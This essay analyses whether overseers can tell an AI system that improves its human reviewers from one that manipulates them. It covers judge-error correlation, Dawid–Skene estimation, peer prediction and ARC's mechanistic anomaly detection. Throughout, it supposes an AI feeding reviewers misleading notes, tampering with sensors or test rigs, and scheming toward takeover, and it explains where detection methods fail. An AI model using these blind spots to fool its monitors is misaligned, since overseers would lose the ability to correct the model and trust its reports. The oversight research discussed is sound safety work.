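The last row shows why the pattern of agreement doesn't establish whether reviewers were improved or misled. Suppose the AI system adds diagrams that make 4 designs in 7 so clear that every reviewer gets them right, and leaves each reviewer's accuracy at 0.7 on the others. Their verdicts then have the same pattern as the partly misled team's, however many reviewers there are. With more reviewers, we can tell that something makes the whole team agree on some designs and not on others, but not whether it is a good diagram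 or a worthless note.

Real panels often agree too much even when no one has tampered with them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators on each item. The models' majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, hardly better than the best single model. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 per cent of those. Nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right on 99.99 per cent of the items on which they all agreed.

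Kohli expresses this as an effective number of votes, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6. Items that were hard for everyone explained only a small part of the shortfall. The effective number for human annotators on the same dataset was 5.79, so people may share fewer mistakes than these models did. But Kohli needed an answer key to calculate φ, and the outsider watching the reviewers doesn't have one.

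### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Statisticians have a well-known way of estimating how often observers are wrong when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where several observers may record the same facts differently. For the reviewers, the method would work as follows:

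1. Make a first guess at how likely each design is to be sound, such as the proportion of reviewers who passed it.
2. Treat those guesses as the answer key. Estimate how often each reviewer passes sound designs and how often each passes flawed ones, as well as the proportion of designs that are sound.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate how likely each design is to be sound, giving more weight to reviewers who seem reliable.
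4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*DawidSkene*, the documentation for the version by Toloka, a data-labelling company, calls step 3 the E-step and step 2 the M-step. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo appear to be right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, and half of the designs are sound. Ana passes a design that Ben and Cleo reject. A majority vote would reject it, but Ana's opinion nearly outweighs the other two. The odds that the design is sound are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.3/0.7), or about 0.96 to 1, so the method would put the chance at 49 per cent.

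A simple case shows how agreement between reviewers carries information about their skill. Assume that half the designs are sound and that reviewers make both kinds of error equally often. Define a reviewer's skill as *c* = 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the share of designs they judge correctly, so that skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For any two reviewers, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their skills. If Ana and Ben agree on 74 per cent of designs, their skills multiply to 0.48. This product doesn't determine either skill, since they could be right 90 and 80 per cent of the time, or 100 and 74. Adding Cleo gives two more products, 0.32 with Ana and 0.24 with Ben. Ana's skill squared is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64.

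So Ana's skill is either 0.8 or −0.8. The three reviewers could be right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, or 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. This ambiguity is called label swapping, because the verdicts stay the same if we swap the names "sound" and "flawed" between the two hidden groups of designs. In practice, people resolve it by assuming that most reviewers do better than chance. That assumption is usually reasonable, but a successful manipulator would have made it false.

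Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) explain when this kind of inference is possible in general in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*. They start from Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three observers who sort items from *r* hidden classes. Each observer has a table of probabilities, with one row per class showing how often the observer gives each answer. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number *I* such that any *I* of its rows are linearly independent, meaning that none of those rows is a weighted sum of the others. If the three ranks add up to at least 2*r* + 2, the pattern of answers determines all the probabilities, except that the class labels can be swapped.

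With two classes, sound and flawed, the ranks must add up to 6. A reviewer who passes sound and flawed designs at different rates has rank 2, so three such reviewers are just enough. If one of them passes both kinds equally often, that reviewer has rank 1 and the condition fails. Two reviewers are never enough by themselves.

The theorem also requires errors to be independent within each class, and someone has to know how many classes there are. If the reviewers sometimes copy a note, there are four classes: designs on which they copy a pass, designs on which they copy a rejection, sound designs they judge for themselves, and flawed designs they judge for themselves. Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ *r*⌉ + 1 yes-or-no observers are enough for *r* classes at almost all error rates, so five are enough for four classes. However, reviewers who are exactly alike, as in the table above, can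 be exceptions and may require a larger panel. Quality may also vary continuously, and *AGORA* (2026) points out that the Dawid–Skene model is wrong in that case.

Three reviewers can't expose a mistaken model because fitting it uses all the information in their verdicts. With two classes, the model has seven unknowns (the proportion of sound designs and two pass rates for each reviewer), and the verdicts provide seven independent frequencies. Four reviewers provide fifteen frequencies for nine unknowns, so partial copying can show up as a poor fit.

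For the fully misled team, though, the model fits perfectly. The verdicts have one common cause with two values, and each reviewer departs from it independently. Given enough reviewers, the method would correctly recover the note's recommendation on nearly every design, and would estimate that each reviewer is 90 per cent accurate. The only error would be to treat "the note recommends a pass" as "the design is sound". That step is an assumption, because the mathematics identifies the common cause without showing that it is the truth.

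### Which common cause is quality?

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that tries to separate quality from other common causes of AI judges' scores. It treats the scores of several judges as the result of one hidden quality factor and some hidden confounders, such as a shared bias towards long answers. In tests on 12 public benchmarks, the method reduced errors by up to 26.8 per cent compared with existing ways of combining scores.

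After finding the hidden factors, they still have to decide which one is quality. For continuous scores, they usually choose the factor that causes the strongest shared variation, and they acknowledge that this works when quality is the dominant influence. That may well be true of judges who simply tend to favour long answers. It's a much less safe assumption when an AI system has influenced every judge, because a persuasive note sent to the whole team could easily be the strongest influence on its verdicts. Another of their rules favours factors that affect the judges evenly, and the note could pass that test too. Their remaining suggestion is to compare the factors with a small set of items that people have rated, which adds evidence from outside the panel.

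Better ways of combining votes haven't solved the problem of shared errors either. For Kohli's panel, the Dawid–Skene method and weighting judges by accuracy recovered at most 11 per cent of the shortfall, even with access to the right answers.

### Paying reviewers to be honest

Another approach is to change what people report instead of analysing the reports afterwards. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed a method they call peer prediction, which pays raters for honesty when nobody can check their ratings.

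Paying people for agreeing discourages unusual opinions. In one example, half of all products are good, and 85 per cent of raters like a good product while 45 per cent like a bad one. A rater who dislikes a product should still think there's a 54 per cent chance that the next rater will like it. If she were paid for agreeing with the next rater, she would do better to pretend that she liked it too.

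Peer prediction instead uses her report to forecast another rater's experience, and pays her according to the forecast's accuracy. If she reports a bad experience, the forecast gives the other rater a 54 per cent chance of a good one. If she reports a good experience, that chance rises to 71 per cent. Her payment is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other rater's actual report, plus a constant if the organisers want to avoid negative payments. After a bad experience, she can expect −0.69 for telling the truth and −0.75 for lying, before any constant is added. She doesn't have to do the calculations herself, as long as she trusts whoever does them.

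Honesty is therefore her best choice if the other raters are honest too. This makes honesty by all raters a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, though it may not be the only one. Miller and colleagues also assume that raters' impressions are independent once the product's quality is fixed, and that the organisers know how often good and bad products impress people.

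The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, doesn't require the organisers to know those probabilities. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They score higher for accurate predictions and for answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people predict. This gives them a reason to report it honestly. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes an experiment in which participants said which items they recognised from a list of brand names and scientific terms, a third of which were made up. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the fake items, and paying people by their scores made them more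 truthful.

A related method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly answer "yes" and expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg answer "no", but they also expect many others to answer "yes". "No" is then more popular than the group predicted, so the method picks it even if most people answered "yes". MIT News reports that this method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting across questions that included state capitals, general knowledge and medical diagnoses.

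This method could help a team in which a few reviewers have recognised the manipulation. Suppose seven out of ten reviewers trust a false note, pass a cracked design and predict that 90 per cent of the team will pass it. The other three find the crack but, knowing about the note, predict that 70 per cent will pass the design. On average the team expects 16 per cent to reject it, but 30 per cent do, so "reject" is the surprisingly popular verdict and the method picks it over the majority's. But an AI system could produce the same numbers by telling three reviewers about an imaginary crack and letting them think they had inside information. The method favours people who think they know something the others don't, whether or not they are right.

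### A shared signal can pay better than the truth

A more basic problem with peer prediction is that it can reward people for reporting anything they all observe. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but anyone can quickly see how long it is or count its grammatical mistakes. If everyone else grades by length, a student can best predict their grades by looking at length too.

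The coin-toss notes have the same effect on the reviewers. Suppose the organisers learn from past verdicts how often reviewers agree and use the logarithmic payment. Honest reviewers who are right 70 per cent of the time average −0.68. The misled team averages −0.47, as does the improved team, because their verdicts are the same. A reviewer on the misled team who ignored the notes and judged each design carefully would average −0.96, because colleagues would agree just half the time.

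Later mechanisms deal with some versions of this problem. One, by Shnayder and colleagues, takes the rate at which two reviewers agree on the same design and subtracts the rate expected when their verdicts are on different designs. If everyone passes everything, both rates are 100 per cent and the reward is zero. Honest reviewers with 0.7 accuracy get 0.58 − 0.5, or 0.08 per design. But the improved and misled teams both get 0.82 − 0.5, or 0.32, because the notes vary from one design to the next just as quality does.

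Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. They consider any mechanism that works for three or more people, uses only their reports, and doesn't require the distribution of signals to be known in advance. Some of these mechanisms make honesty at least as rewarding for everyone as any other equilibrium, but only if each person has a single private signal about each item. Once people can also see an irrelevant signal, every such mechanism loses this guarantee in some situations. If the useful signal takes effort to obtain and the irrelevant one doesn't, there are situations in which everyone would be better off reporting the irrelevant one. The proof takes two signals, the first rewarded at least as well as the second, and supposes that the first is irrelevant, which a mechanism that uses only reports cannot detect.

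Experiments suggest that people sometimes exploit peer prediction, which pays them according to how their reports compare with other people's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 study by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game and could see what each combination of reports would pay. The workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and they were less honest than people who had no incentive to be truthful. The game lasted many rounds, which made coordination fairly easy. Other studies that Gao and colleagues cite found truthful reporting, so the evidence is mixed.

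Evidence from AI systems is more encouraging. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) measured how much one model's answer helped a small language model, which they call the expert, predict another model's answer. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters.

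Collusion was harder to handle. In one test with four participants, the scores favoured honesty when one participant was deceptive but favoured deception when two or three were. In another test with a smaller expert, honesty did better, though the results were less clear when three out of four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone, and they leave collusion for further research. The theorems also assume each participant has a single private answer to report or distort, so they don't cover a note that everyone has seen. An AI system that influences all of its overseers would create both problems.

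They do suggest why truth might have an advantage that the coin-toss model leaves out. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong, while someone who gets it wrong can't easily predict the right answer. If the AI system's notes misled reviewers in a predictable way, a reviewer who understood the design could help predict even the misled verdicts. But knowing that a design is sound doesn't help anyone predict verdicts decided by a coin toss.

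Paying reviewers for honesty may not help if they have been fooled, because someone who sincerely believes a false note is already reporting what they believe. The payments could even discourage a reviewer who doesn't believe the note from saying so. Miller and colleagues discuss "yes-men", who know something about the product and something about what their boss will think of it. No scoring rule can get them to reveal only what they know about the product. A reviewer who finds a crack but knows that the others have read a note recommending a pass is in much the same position.

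Gao and colleagues suggest occasionally comparing reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant who marks some of the essays. In their simplest scheme, reviewers whose work is checked earn a reward based on this comparison, and the rest receive a fixed payment. If careful work takes 1 point of effort and earns 5 points more than guesswork when checked, checking one report in five is enough to make the effort worthwhile. At least for the mechanisms they examined, adding peer prediction doesn't reduce the number of checks needed, and usually increases it, because the checks then have to outweigh the reward for going along with everyone else.

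### Does the approval rate give manipulation away?

An AI system that manipulates its reviewers presumably does so to get its work approved, so a sudden rise in approvals might seem more revealing than agreement among them. If half of the designs are sound, and reviewers reject sound designs as often as they pass flawed ones, they pass half of the designs whether they are right 70 or 90 per cent of the time. A team that starts passing 74 per cent would therefore look suspicious.

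But the AI system also produces the designs, and these may have improved. Suppose 80 per cent of them are now sound and the reviewers are right 90 per cent of the time. They pass 74 per cent of the designs (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Now suppose only half the designs are sound, the system recommends a pass in its notes 80 per cent of the time regardless of quality, and the reviewers follow the notes 90 per cent of the time. They again pass 74 per cent. With any number of reviewers, each combination of verdicts is as common in the first case as in the second, although the reviewers are right 90 per cent of the time in the first and 50 per cent in the second.

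Genuine improvement can also move the approval rate in either direction. If 70 per cent of designs are sound, raising reviewers' accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9 increases approvals from 58 to 66 per cent. If only 30 per cent are sound, the same improvement reduces approvals from 42 to 34 per cent. So a rise or fall in approvals doesn't prove whether the system is honest.

The approval rate becomes more useful if someone knows how many designs are sound. If half are sound and a reviewer passes 74 per cent, the reviewer must have passed at least 24 flawed designs in every 100. This shows that something is wrong, though the cause could be an honest mistake. The approval rate also wouldn't reveal a system that persuaded the reviewer to approve a dangerous design and reject a sound one, because the total would stay the same.

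Someone could estimate the proportion of sound designs by building and testing a random sample. But they would then know which of those designs were sound, and they could learn much more by comparing these results with the reviewers' verdicts than by looking at the approval rate.

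## Can tracing the causes of agreement separate help from tampering?

The improved team and the misled team returned identical verdicts, but the improved team was responding to the designs and the misled team to a note. Tracing the verdicts back to their causes might reveal this difference, even though counting them can't.

Reviewers may not be able to tell whether a note or the design itself won their approval, because people misled by a note think they are judging the design. The AI system's internal calculations may provide better evidence. If the system wrote the notes because it predicted that they would win approval, those calculations must somehow link the notes to approval, and that link should differ from the one between sound designs and approval.

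Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to exploit such differences. Paul Christiano's 2022 account for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) applies it to the diamond in the vault:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond looks safe on camera and really is safe.
2. Find an explanation of why the AI's predictor forecasts footage of a diamond in those cases. The explanation must refer to the predictor's internal calculations, since "training made it accurate" would fit almost any predictor.
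3. When the predictor forecasts good footage in a new case, check whether the same explanation covers it.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. In the trusted cases, the picture stays the same because light keeps bouncing off atoms that have barely moved. During the swap the atoms do move, and the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the original explanation doesn't cover this footage.

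Mark Xu, who worked on the method with Christiano, compared it with ordinary anomaly detection in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. A factory might reject any widget whose measurements are far from average. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual reasoning behind a result, even if the result is ordinary. If a model adds larger numbers than any in its training data but uses the same procedure, that isn't an anomaly.

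Filan asked about an AI that plans to behave until day 50 and then take over. If training stops at day 40, the AI will have behaved well throughout. Xu replied that any explanation of this good behaviour has to include the fact that the AI's check for whether it is day 50 always gave the same answer. On day 50 the answer changes and the explanation no longer holds, which is a warning even if nobody knows what the AI will do next.

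### What an explanation looks like

ARC didn't have a satisfactory definition of "explanation" in 2022, but its *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives a small example. In an imaginary grid, cells switch between alive and dead according to fixed rules. Scientists can see only two of the cells, through sensors A and B. Each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 per cent of steps, but it does so on 0.01 per cent, a hundred times as often.

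The scientists train a model to reproduce these readings and then look inside it for the reason. Their first, crude estimate treats every cell as independent and is far too low. They then account for "gliders", patterns of five live cells that sometimes form and move one square diagonally every four steps. If nothing is in its way, a glider passes A and then, 100 steps later, B. Including this raises the estimate to about 0.004 per cent, which is much closer but still too low.

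ARC calls this a heuristic argument. It is not a proof, because further considerations could change the estimate. The scientists check whether the argument covers a new pair of readings by checking whether a glider formed in the model's simulation and had a clear path. ARC hopes to automate this check for explanations much too large for a person to read.

### Which reasons to trust

A large model may predict good footage for thousands of different reasons, and nobody could label each one good or bad. Christiano's rule doesn't need these labels because it is based on how common each reason is.

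In the simplest version, *N* separate reasons produce the good-looking result, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_N in the trusted data. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but the people who prepared the data are confident that the bad ones have a total probability below a small number ε. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the result, meaning that its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p*_N). For each new case, the rule calculates the fraction of the result that each plausibly good set explains and uses the lowest. If any plausibly good set leaves the result unexplained, the rule treats the case as suspect.

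Suppose an AI system predicts unanimous approval of its designs for one of three reasons: the design is plainly sound (probability 0.70), the reviewers do a calculation that shows it is sound (0.29), or a misleading drawing hides a flaw (0.01). The overseers see only a list of three unlabelled reasons. They set ε at 0.02, so a plausibly good set of reasons has to explain at least 0.98 of the effect.

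| Set of reasons | Share of the effect it explains | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| First, second and third | 1.00 | Yes |
| First and second | 0.99 | Yes |
| First and third | 0.71 | No |
| Second and third | 0.30 | No |
| Any one alone | 0.70 at most | No |

If a new design wins approval because it is plainly sound or because of the calculation, both plausibly good sets explain the approval completely, and the rule accepts it. If a misleading drawing causes the approval, the set containing only plain soundness and the calculation explains none of it, so the lowest figure is zero and the rule flags the case. If plain soundness accounts for 60 per cent of an approval and the drawing for the other 40, the lowest figure is 60 per cent.

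The rule flags the drawing because it is rare, not because it is misleading. When the reasons are separate, the rule flags exactly those that account for a share ε or less of the effect. A reason that never occurred in the trusted data has a share of zero, so the rule always flags it, even if it is a new stress test that shows that an odd-looking design is sound.

The choice of ε therefore matters a lot. At 0.005, only the full set of three reasons would be plausibly good, and the rule would not flag the misleading drawing. At 0.35, soundness alone would be enough, and the rule would flag every approval that rested on a calculation. Christiano gives an extreme example in which ε is one in a billion but a billion equally common kinds of object permanence keep the diamond on camera. The rule then can't distinguish any of them from tampering. He considers such false alarms mild and manageable,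 since people could choose a smaller ε or have the AI favour plans that work for common reasons.

A smaller ε requires cleaner data, and it's hard to know how clean the data are. Xu suggested starting with an untrained AI, which acts at random and so can't carry out a plan to deceive every sensor. One could then check whether the trained AI's results look good for the same reasons as the untrained AI's. He admitted he didn't fully understand how this would work.

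The rule also needs a limit on how the reasons can be divided up, because otherwise it would flag every new design. Any new design has some feature that was rare in the trusted data, such as a part number ending in 4471. An explanation that covers only designs without that feature could still account for nearly all the trusted approvals, but not for the new one. ARC hopes to prevent this by allowing only "subsets" of one good explanation, so that nobody can add irrelevant conditions.

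### When the reason is new and good

If new cases resemble the trusted ones, false alarms should be rare. Xu estimated that with a million trusted cases, the rate would be around one in a million, because almost anything that happens would have happened before. This estimate doesn't help much with an AI system that changes its reviewers' working conditions, since the system is meant to bring about something the old data don't contain.

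Christiano raised this problem himself. The diamond can look safe because nobody tried to steal it, because someone tried and a clever defence stopped them, or because someone tampered with the sensors. He thinks the method can probably distinguish tampering from a clever defence. But if the trusted data contain no robberies, the method may also distinguish the defence from a day when nobody tried to steal the diamond, so a clever defence can set off the alarm.

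He suggested the method might still be useful. An AI limited to familiar mechanisms could do things no person can, and in some applications people could examine whatever the method flags. The second suggestion has a problem when the AI has changed its reviewers, because the people examining what was flagged may be the ones whose judgement is in doubt.

In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, a reader called Vaniver argued that the important cases typically involve unusual reasons. For example, people want AI to find a safe cure for cancer, but no trusted data can show a patient recovering "for the normal reason" if nobody has yet recovered that way. Christiano replied that the patient needn't be healthy for the normal reason, as long as the camera shows a healthy patient for the normal reason, which is that there is one in front of it.

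Xu similarly wanted the diamond to appear on camera "for the normal reason", but allowed it to be in the vault "for any reason". Filan imagined a case where the devil turns up and the AI has to beat him at chess to keep the diamond. Xu wanted a method that would permit the chess match but not a doctored camera. Such a method has to identify the point in the chain of causes where the diamond is safe, then allow novelty before that point and reject it afterward.

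### Finding the event with two sensors

A single camera can't identify that point. Its picture has a long chain of causes, from the robber's decision to stay at home to the light entering the lens, and nothing in the picture shows which link is the diamond's safety. Christiano proposes adding a second sensor that works differently, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and finding where the two chains of causes first meet when traced backwards. The chains meet at "the diamond is safe" whether nobody came or a defence worked, but not if a robber doctored the camera and weighed down the plate.

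Xu illustrated the idea with a diamond that is present half the time and two working sensors, so each sensor is on 50 per cent of the time. If the sensors were independent, both would be on at once 25 per cent of the time, but they are both on 50 per cent of the time. The difference, 0.25, is their covariance, which measures how strongly two readings rise and fall together. All of it comes from variation in whether the diamond is there.

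Christiano's version treats this covariance as something that needs an explanation of its own. His example has these links, where Var stands for variation and Cov for covariance:

- no theft → diamond safe
- clever defence → diamond safe
- diamond safe → camera looks good
- diamond safe → plate looks good
- Var(diamond safe) → Cov(camera looks good, plate looks good)
- robber tampers → camera looks good
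- robber tampers → plate looks good
- Var(robber tampers) → Cov(camera looks good, plate looks good)

For each new case, the method searches for explanations that capture at least 1 − ε of the sensors' agreement in the trusted data and also explain why each sensor looks good in the new case. From these, it picks the one that explains the least of the sensors' agreement in the new case. If that agreement remains unexplained, the method flags the case.

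When a robber tampers, the explanation has to include the links from tampering to each sensor. But it can leave out the last link in the list, because tampering contributed almost nothing to the agreement in the trusted data. The explanation then accounts for the camera and the plate separately but not for their agreement, so the method flags the case.

The result is different for a clever defence. The explanation must include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, because nothing else accounts for the camera's reading. It must also include the link from the diamond's safety to the sensors' agreement, because that link produced nearly all the agreement in the trusted data. Together these links explain the agreement in the new case, so the method accepts the defence even though it is new.

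Xu conceded that it may seem absurd to explain why each of two sensors is on without explaining why both are, but said that these explanations needn't include every logical consequence of what they contain. For example, one could assume that the two sensors never malfunction together. The warning sign is that this assumption reduces the ability to predict the trusted data by perhaps a thousandth, but gets the result completely wrong in a case where both sensors do malfunction.

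He gave a toy example with five levers that each cost a dollar to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, and the fourth and fifth each turn on one of the two sensors. An AI that looks for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors will pull the last two levers. With the two-sensor rule, it would have to spend an extra dollar to build the wall.

Filan objected that tampering also has a common cause, the AI's goal of making the diamond look safe. Xu answered that an explanation has to go through the particular actions that affected each sensor, but he called this part of the theory confusing. It also isn't clear what covariance means in a single case, and *Finding gliders in the game of life* says that ARC didn't know whether the proposal would work.

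### When the sensors are people

Filan also asked what would happen if two of the sensors were people who watch camera feeds and report whether humanity is flourishing. An AI might keep them from getting ill, give them stimulants, help them focus, or help them talk to each other. Any of these could change how closely their reports agree, so he wondered whether the method would flag harmless improvements. Xu said that he was "not sure what the answer is".

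He didn't go through the different kinds of help, so the analysis here is an extrapolation from the two-sensor rule, not something ARC has proposed. Suppose the verdicts of two reviewers, Ana and Ben, replace the camera and the plate, and the soundness of the design replaces the diamond's safety. The trusted data come from the reviewers' office before the AI system changed anything, when they were usually tired and worked separately.

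| Change | What happens to the causal links | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A new alloy makes designs stronger | Soundness has a new cause | The method accepts it |
| Rest | The links from design to verdicts get stronger | It flags verdicts that depended on rest, unless the trusted data include enough rested reviewers |
| Fewer interruptions | Some links from evidence to verdicts disappear | It may miss the loss of useful evidence |
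| A shared stress test | A test result now comes between design and verdicts | It flags verdicts that depended on the test. Once the data include the test, it may accept a false result |
| Reviewers talk to each other | One reviewer's verdict now affects another's | It flags verdicts that depended on talking. Once the data include talking, it may accept a shared mistake |
| Coin-toss notes | Verdicts have a new common cause unrelated to the design | It flags them |

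In the last row, tracing causes improves on statistics because approvals that come from a note have a different causal history from approvals that come from a design, even when the verdicts are identical. The method would detect the notes even though they are a single common cause, as long as they contributed almost nothing to the agreement in the trusted data.

Like the clever defence, the new alloy comes before the event that the overseers care about, where the method was built to tolerate novelty. Rest comes after that event, and it strengthens existing links without adding new ones. When half of the designs are sound and each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, the covariance between Ana's and Ben's verdicts is 0.09. If rest makes them right 90 per cent of the time, the covariance rises to 0.16.

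Ana and Ben agree in passing 64 per cent of sound designs when tired and 81 per cent when rested. If rest never makes anyone miss something they would otherwise have noticed, about a fifth of the joint approvals depend on it. The old explanation covers the other approvals, because even tired reviewers would have passed those designs. So the method would tend to flag exactly the verdicts that the AI system had improved.

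To avoid this, the trusted data would have to include reviewers who were rested for ordinary reasons, such as a holiday. If ε were 0.02, no plausibly good explanation could leave out rested reviewers who accounted for 10 per cent of the agreement in those data, but one could if they accounted for only 1 per cent, and the false alarms would return. The method would also need a way to recognise rest, perhaps by combining a sleep tracker with a reaction test, as it uses a camera and a plate to recognise safety. It could then accept rested reviewers whatever made them rested. But it would probably still flag a harmless new stimulant, because the stimulant would affect reviewers' judgement by an unfamiliar route.

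Removing interruptions could cause the opposite error. If the AI system blocks a phone call about a crack, Ana and Ben pass the design because the drawing looks fine and nobody has told them about a problem. They have passed many designs for that reason, so the method may find nothing unusual. It looks for new causes of a good report, so it may miss the removal of something that would have led to a bad one.

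### Where the reviewers' evidence meets

The stress test shows a more serious weakness. The method identifies the last cause that the sensors share. For the camera and the pressure plate, this is the diamond, because one responds to light and the other to weight. If Ana and Ben both rely on one test result, the last cause they share is that result. An AI system that altered the test rig would act before the point that the method protects, as a clever defence does. The method might accept the false result for the same reason that it accepts the defence.

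This problem could exist even before the AI system offers any help. Reviewers who judge a design from the same drawing share the drawing as a cause, so the method would guard against tampering between the drawing and the verdict but allow anything that made the drawing look good. The people in Filan's example who watch the same camera feeds have the same problem. The method needs reviewers who learn about the design in different ways. If Ana studied the drawing while Ben loaded a prototype until it bent, the shared cause of their evidence would be the design itself.

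Conversation has a similar effect. When Ana tells Ben her conclusion, her opinion becomes a cause of both their verdicts. If the trusted data include many such conversations, the method can accept agreement that comes entirely from Ana's opinion, whether or not she was right about a crack. To avoid this, it would need to compare verdicts the reviewers gave before they spoke, or add a reviewer who wasn't part of the conversation.

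All of this assumes that the AI system's predictor represents the reviewers in some detail. It might have learned only that reviewers approve more designs on Thursdays, and not why. ARC's current plan allows some facts about the outside world to enter an explanation unexplained. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano gives the example that typing an expression into a calculator gives the right answer. "Rested reviewers notice more cracks" could be another such fact. But if the explanation contained only "reviewers usually pass sound designs", and not how they do so, the method could not distinguish reviewers changed by sleep from reviewers changed by flattery.

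In the most cautious arrangement Xu suggested, the AI would only protect people from threats, and people would make all improvements to sensors and to themselves. People could also ask for familiar things that would help them, such as food, by pointing to the normal causes of past experiences. He thought it would be much harder to ask for a better camera this way.

He also suggested making changes slowly. If someone adds a sixth camera to a set of five, the AI will ignore it by default, because the trusted data describe safety in terms of five cameras. People could use the original five to confirm that all is well, collect new trusted data with all six, and repeat the analysis. Filan pointed out that this always leaves some sensors unchanged. In the office, Ben and Cleo could keep their old hours while Ana started the sleep schedule, and check her verdicts before anyone treated them as trusted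 data. Xu thought this approach should work but said he hadn't considered it carefully and that such questions were mostly outside his work.

### Doubts about the method

In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, Ramana Kumar raised a different worry, that an explanation of a model's calculations might cover both trusted and tampered cases because the model's concept of a diamond differs from ours in ways that don't show up in the trusted data. Christiano replied that this is harmless as long as some other explanation covers the trusted data but not the tampered case, since the rule uses the least favourable explanation. He couldn't see how every explanation of the trusted data could also cover the tampered case, and asked for a concrete example.

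Human reviewers may provide one. A model could predict their verdicts from whether a design looks sound to a trained engineer, without representing whether it is sound. Looking sound and being sound would coincide throughout the trusted data. If a misleading drawing then made a flawed design look sound, the reviewers would approve it for the normal reason, and the method would find nothing wrong. It's unclear whether this is a failure of the method, because the AI system may not know about the flaw, in which case there is no hidden knowledge to find.

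Kumar also complained that the approach can't be falsified. If "the model knows the diamond has gone" just means that the normal explanation no longer applies, the method succeeds by definition. Christiano disagreed, because people could falsify the approach by finding a model that plainly uses two different mechanisms that no heuristic argument can tell apart.

Christiano gave an example from number theory. If *n* is prime, then *x*ⁿ and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. This gives a quick test for primes, but a few composite numbers, such as 561, pass it for every *x*. These Carmichael numbers pass by coincidence, much as a doctored camera shows a diamond. Mathematicians have efficient ways to tell them apart from primes. Christiano knew of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms produced the same output and no efficient method could tell them apart, but he had no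 general argument that such a method must exist.

### How far ARC has got

David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theoretical research from October 2023 to January 2025, is more pessimistic in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). In one of his examples, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so the diamond drops back into place. He doubts that anyone could define "the usual reason" broadly enough to include this battle without also including tampering.

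Matolcsi's former colleagues agreed that the basic method would flag such a case, but they disagreed with him about how often false alarms would happen. He expected them constantly, whenever a robber brought a slightly different drilling machine. Others expected them only in more outlandish situations, such as a battle between robot swarms. He wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, because ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm that could settle it. The difference matters for overseers because a new sleep schedule is closer to a different drill than to a robot battle, so on his view it could easily set off the alarm.

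Matolcsi also questioned whether checking for "the usual reason" would catch a scheming AI. An AI that behaves well to gain power, and later betrays people to gain power, has arguably had the same reason all along. Likewise, an AI that always does whatever wins the most approvals might have one reason for both the sleep schedule and the flattery. Xu answered a similar objection by leaving the AI's choice of plan out of the analysis and examining only how the plan leads to a good-looking result. Sleep and flattery would then differ again, because they affect the verdicts by different routes.

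An ARC researcher who replied to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* said the method's false alarms were among the objections that worried them most, but that Christiano still thought the problem could be solved. ARC has also considered a different fix, which checks whether half-finished tampering would make the sensors' readings contradict each other. Matolcsi thought this idea was clever but only loosely connected to the rest of ARC's work.

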